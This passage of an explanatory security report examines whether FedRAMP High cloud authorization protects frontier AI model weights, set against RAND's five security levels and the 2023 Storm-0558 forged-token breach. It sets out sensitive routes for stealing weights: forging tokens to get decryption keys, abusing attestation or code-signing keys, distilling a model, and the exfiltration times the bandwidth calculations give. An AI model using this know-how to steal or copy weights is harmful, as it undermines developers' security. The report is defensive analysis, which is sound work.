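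The same weights may also exist outside the authorized service. An ambassador's official mailbox is in one government environment, but a developer that sells a model to both companies and agencies probably keeps copies in ordinary commercial data centers. A thief could target those copies instead of the ones in GovCloud. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route. Each additional cloud provider adds another identity system that might accept a forged token.

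### Proposals to require FedRAMP High

RAND's benchmark for developers that want to withstand most state-backed hacking includes controls commensurate with FedRAMP High, but RAND says they do not necessarily need the certification.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose technical members include security engineers from frontier AI companies. Their requirements add to SP 800-53, the federal control catalog, and they expect most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply as well. They plan to map the standard against Impact Level 6, a Defense Department level for which FedRAMP High is one of the reference frameworks. The draft treats FedRAMP High as a starting point and concentrates on what it lacks.

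The US government briefly brought FedRAMP's assessors into its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced controls on advanced chips and certain closed model weights, and updated a program for approving data centers. According to Coalfire, data centers in that program needed an attestation from a FedRAMP-accredited assessor that had already certified a provider at the High level. Coalfire had a commercial interest in the requirement because it offered to do this work, and it was also one of the assessors in the GCC High dispute. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so weight holders can treat it as a precedent but can't rely on it as a rule.

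Another possibility is a compliance system designed for AI companies. A later RAND report examines how the government and developers could strengthen security, using case studies of the rules for nuclear, chemical and health care organizations.

### Where High falls among RAND's five levels

RAND sorts security by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels before it.

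| Security level | Attackers | Some of the measures RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and hardware security keys for people with access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, and software that makes them hard to copy |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
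| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network or inside specialized hardware |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top levels ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the levels as a way to calibrate security, not as a formal standard.

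A FedRAMP High authorization does not correspond to any one of RAND's security levels. RAND lists the High controls as one item among dozens at SL4, so a service could have them and still lack most of the others. RAND gives GovCloud as an example of the dedicated cloud network it expects at SL3, but SL3 has other requirements, such as not sharing machines that store weights with other organizations. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room, which RAND suspected standard cloud services could not provide.

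Storm-0558 is probably the kind of attacker that SL4 is meant to stop. It is a capable state-affiliated group, and RAND thinks that probably only very well-resourced attackers can steal a secret that undermines a whole login protocol. RAND cites the 2023 breach as an example of an attack through a supplier. Since the High baseline added little that would have stopped that breach, a developer can't assume that High authorization alone would keep a similar group away from its weights.

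SL5 was not achievable when RAND published its report. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to achieve it. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. If so, criminal groups may gain abilities that only states have now, and a developer that chose SL3 to defend against today's criminals would need a higher level.

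### From a forged token to readable weights

Cloud providers encrypt stored files, so it may seem that a thief who reached the weights would get only scrambled data. But the provider has to decrypt them for its own servers, and it needs some way to recognize those servers. A common design works like this:

1. The storage service encrypts the weights with a data key.
2. A key management service encrypts the data key with a master key, which it never releases. The storage service keeps the encrypted data key beside the file.
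3. When a model server starts, it presents a token that names its own account. It asks the storage service for the file and the key management service to decrypt the data key.
4. Both services check the token, look up what the account is allowed to do and comply. The server can now decrypt the weights.

A thief who could forge tokens for this cloud could forge one for the model server's account and make the same two requests. The services would return the encrypted file and the key that decrypts it. RAND recommends 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2, but the longer key makes no difference because the thief never has to break the encryption.

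This would work only if the stolen key were valid for both services and the thief knew the right account name. If the services refused requests from outside a particular network, the thief would first need a machine inside it. Some clouds do not rely on the kind of token that Storm-0558 forged; Amazon's, for example, uses signed requests. The 2023 breach is a reason to examine other clouds for the same weakness, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

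Emergency accounts may be more useful to a thief than a server's account. RAND's experts warned that a few people in operations or legal departments can have "break glass" access to sensitive information, including all the relevant encryption keys. A token forged in one of their names could give access to much more than a single model. At SL5, RAND would remove such access to the keys that protect weights, even though losing a key would then make the data unrecoverable.

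An attacker could also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In model distillation, the attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains an imitation on them. Developers try to prevent this by limiting how much each customer can query the model, but someone who can forge tokens could pose as thousands of customers and stay under the limit for each. RAND therefore recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users at once.

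Attackers could steal some of an AI company's secrets by the same method used in 2023, because a developer that guards its weights very carefully might still discuss its best training methods by email. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

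### Customer-held keys

A developer can ask to control the keys that encrypt its weights. Cloud companies use similar names for two quite different arrangements.

In the more common arrangement, the developer chooses who may use the key and when to replace it, but the key stays in the provider's key management service. That service authenticates callers by the provider's tokens, so it would accept a forged token for an approved account. A thief might even be able to use a forged token to pose as the developer's administrator and change the list of approved accounts.

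In the stricter arrangement, the developer keeps the master key in a system outside the cloud, and the provider has to send a request whenever it wants to decrypt something. Stored weights then no longer depend on a master key held by the provider, and the developer can see every request and refuse them all in an emergency. But the developer's system has to verify that each request is genuine. If it relies on the provider's tokens to do this, a forged token works again. If it uses separate credentials, the developer has to protect them, and a small company may do that less well than a large cloud provider.

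Neither arrangement protects the weights while a model is running, because the server has already decrypted them. It also matters which customer holds the key. Amazon's announcement of Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control. These safeguards protect the customer's data from other people but don't give the developer control of the weights.

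### Hardware key stores

A provider can reduce the danger from its token-signing key by keeping the key in a hardware security module. An intruder should then be unable to take the key, but could still request signatures while inside the provider's network.

A module that holds the storage master key protects it from copying but helps less against forged tokens. The module decrypts data keys for authorized callers, and a caller with a forged token looks authorized.

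RAND suggests putting the weights into a similar device. It would hold the complete model, accept prompts, return answers and allow some carefully limited training, but its hardware would have no command for exporting the weights. A thief with a perfect forged token could then ask the model questions but not copy it. RAND considers this much more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no such device. Because a large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, engineers would have to protect the connections as well as the chips.

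### Confidential computing

The nearest available technology is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. To get the key to the weights, the processor must first send an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the program it is running. A key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and releases the key only if the program is on an approved list.

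An ordinary forged login token would fail this check because it contains no valid attestation. Confidential computing can thus remove the provider's token-signing key from the chain. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights.

But attestation adds new keys that an attacker could steal. Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge a statement that a genuine chip was running an approved program, send it from an ordinary computer and receive the key to the weights. This is the same kind of forgery as in 2023, except that the attacker would impersonate a chip instead of a diplomat. If each chip has its own attestation key, one stolen key exposes less, and the maker can revoke it. Theft of the maker's root key, which certifies all the others, would be at least as dangerous as the theft of Microsoft's signing key.

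The key used to approve programs matters as much. A thief who held it could sign a program that sends out the weights, and a genuine chip would run it and correctly attest to it. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. Anyone who can edit the list of approved programs has similar power, so if the provider's administrators control the list with ordinary tokens, a forged token could bypass the whole system. In the strongest version, which combines the two methods, the developer keeps the master key outside the cloud and decides for itself which attestations to accept.

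The hardware also has gaps. RAND requires the protected area to resist physical attack, but the graphics processors of 2024 did not. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs still do not try to defend against physical attacks. They also warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to leak data that no single operation would leak.

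Amazon says that the engine behind the models approved in June 2026 has "zero operator access". This would help protect against a bribed or careless employee. But the announcement doesn't explain how Amazon achieves it, and the restriction might not stop an attacker who forges a token for a machine's account instead of an employee's.

### How long the theft would take

Their large size gives model weights one major security advantage over email. Exchange Online has to send small amounts of data to millions of people. Weights normally need to leave a data center only when the developer moves a model, and the answers that users receive are tiny by comparison. A developer can therefore keep weights behind a few outbound connections with limited bandwidth.

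Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights occupy one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy them is

*time* = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ *rate in bits per second*

Copying one terabyte of weights at one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data center, takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. RAND points out that models still perform decently with half a byte for each parameter, so a thief might compress the weights first and halve the time.

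| Outgoing speed | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 2.2 megabits per second | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years |

Storm-0558 is known to have had access to enterprise mail for about six weeks. In the same time, a thief could copy a terabyte of model weights at about 2.2 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream usually uses. Nobody would notice that in a large data center from the volume of traffic alone.

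The bottom row of the table shows RAND's SL4 limit. RAND suggests that data equal to no more than about five percent of the weights' size should be able to leave a protected site in a year, and that hardware should enforce this, for example with cables that cannot carry more. A forged token could not raise that limit, because a cable's capacity does not depend on authentication. In six weeks, a thief would get about 6 gigabytes of the terabyte. Thiergart and colleagues also want physical limits, so that the weights stay inside even if every other protection fails.

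A popular service would be hard to run within this limit. At roughly four characters per token (the word fragments that a model produces), 12.7 kilobits per second is about 400 tokens per second for the entire site, enough for around eight simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each. A provider could build more protected sites, but each would need its own copy of the weights, and a thief with access to twenty sites could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

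Both groups may be right about different settings. A research site where a hundred people work on an unreleased model could probably work under a strict limit. A public service probably couldn't, although it could still let only short passages of text leave and investigate anything else. RAND also advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because thieves may find better ways to compress them or need only part of a model. A tenfold reduction would cut the 20 years in the table to two.

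Limiting outbound bandwidth works only if every connection out of the data center is slow. If a developer normally sends new models to other data centers over a fast network, an attacker could use that network to steal the weights quickly. Thiergart and colleagues would require the developer to move large transfers on encrypted physical media instead, though they admit that this could make it impractical to train one model at several distant sites.

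Limiting how fast data can leave the cloud also gives defenders time. A thief copying model weights at one gigabit per second would finish on the first morning, so defenders could be too late even if they noticed the intruder within two days, as the State Department may have done.

Microsoft could end Storm-0558's access by revoking the stolen key, but it could not take back the emails the group had already copied, and a developer could not take back stolen weights. Most emails lose their value as events move on, but a thief can keep using a stolen model for new work. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. The thief could also run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

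### A useful floor or false assurance

Authorization can serve as a minimum standard because most attackers use simpler methods than forging tokens, and FedRAMP's routine requirements help against those methods. RAND advises developers to get the basic security levels working well before spending heavily on advanced ones, and notes that organizations gain many protections just by using modern cloud platforms. A young AI company that built its own data center might easily do worse. Thiergart and colleagues chose SP 800-53 partly because many organizations already use it, so a developer in an authorized cloud would not have to start over.

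The case against is that buyers may mistake the label for a security rating. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* stresses that FedRAMP's new classes do not rate how secure a service is. A developer would be badly mistaken to assume that a "Class D" or "High" service is safe from foreign intelligence services. RAND also warns that detailed requirements can distract an organization from its specific needs. For a company that holds model weights, those needs include protecting signing keys and limiting outgoing bandwidth.

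FedRAMP High would be a sensible minimum for a cloud that holds valuable weights, but a poor substitute for SL4. A law that required only FedRAMP authorization might even make weights less safe, if developers then felt free to stop asking about the cloud's security.

### What a weight holder could ask for

RAND's idea of independent security layers is a good way to look for the weakness that Storm-0558 exploited. A layer counts as independent only if it is believed to hold when every other layer has failed. RAND expects two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To apply this, a developer can assume that an attacker already has the provider's most powerful signing key and work out what would still protect the weights. If the storage permissions, encryption and alarms all depend on the same tokens, they count as one layer, however many controls an assessor has approved.

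The 2023 breach and RAND's benchmarks together suggest some specific evidence to request:

- a list of every signing key that the storage, key management and model-serving systems accept, with its age and the date on which they will stop accepting it
- the results of tests with tokens that carry a valid signature from the wrong key
- a live copy of every decryption request, sent to a system that the developer runs and that does not use the provider's logins
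- the physical capacity of each outgoing connection, and the results of attempts to smuggle out dummy weights
- the names of those who can approve programs for the chips or change the conditions for releasing a key
- an account of which other networks can receive files from the system that signs tokens

RAND already recommends some of these tests. At SL3, an elite outside team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. At SL4, software inside the protected site keeps trying to contact the internet, and specialists search by hand for other ways out. A provider could add a test token signed with its real key, to show which systems a forged token could reach.

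Providers may refuse some of these requests. Microsoft failed for three years to give FedRAMP the diagrams it wanted. A frontier developer has more leverage than most agencies because it buys a great deal of computing power and can require the evidence before moving its weights. The developer would also have good reason to keep the answers secret, since a list of keys and exits would help an attacker. Outsiders would then need an independent reviewer to examine the evidence for them, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did for Microsoft's email cloud.
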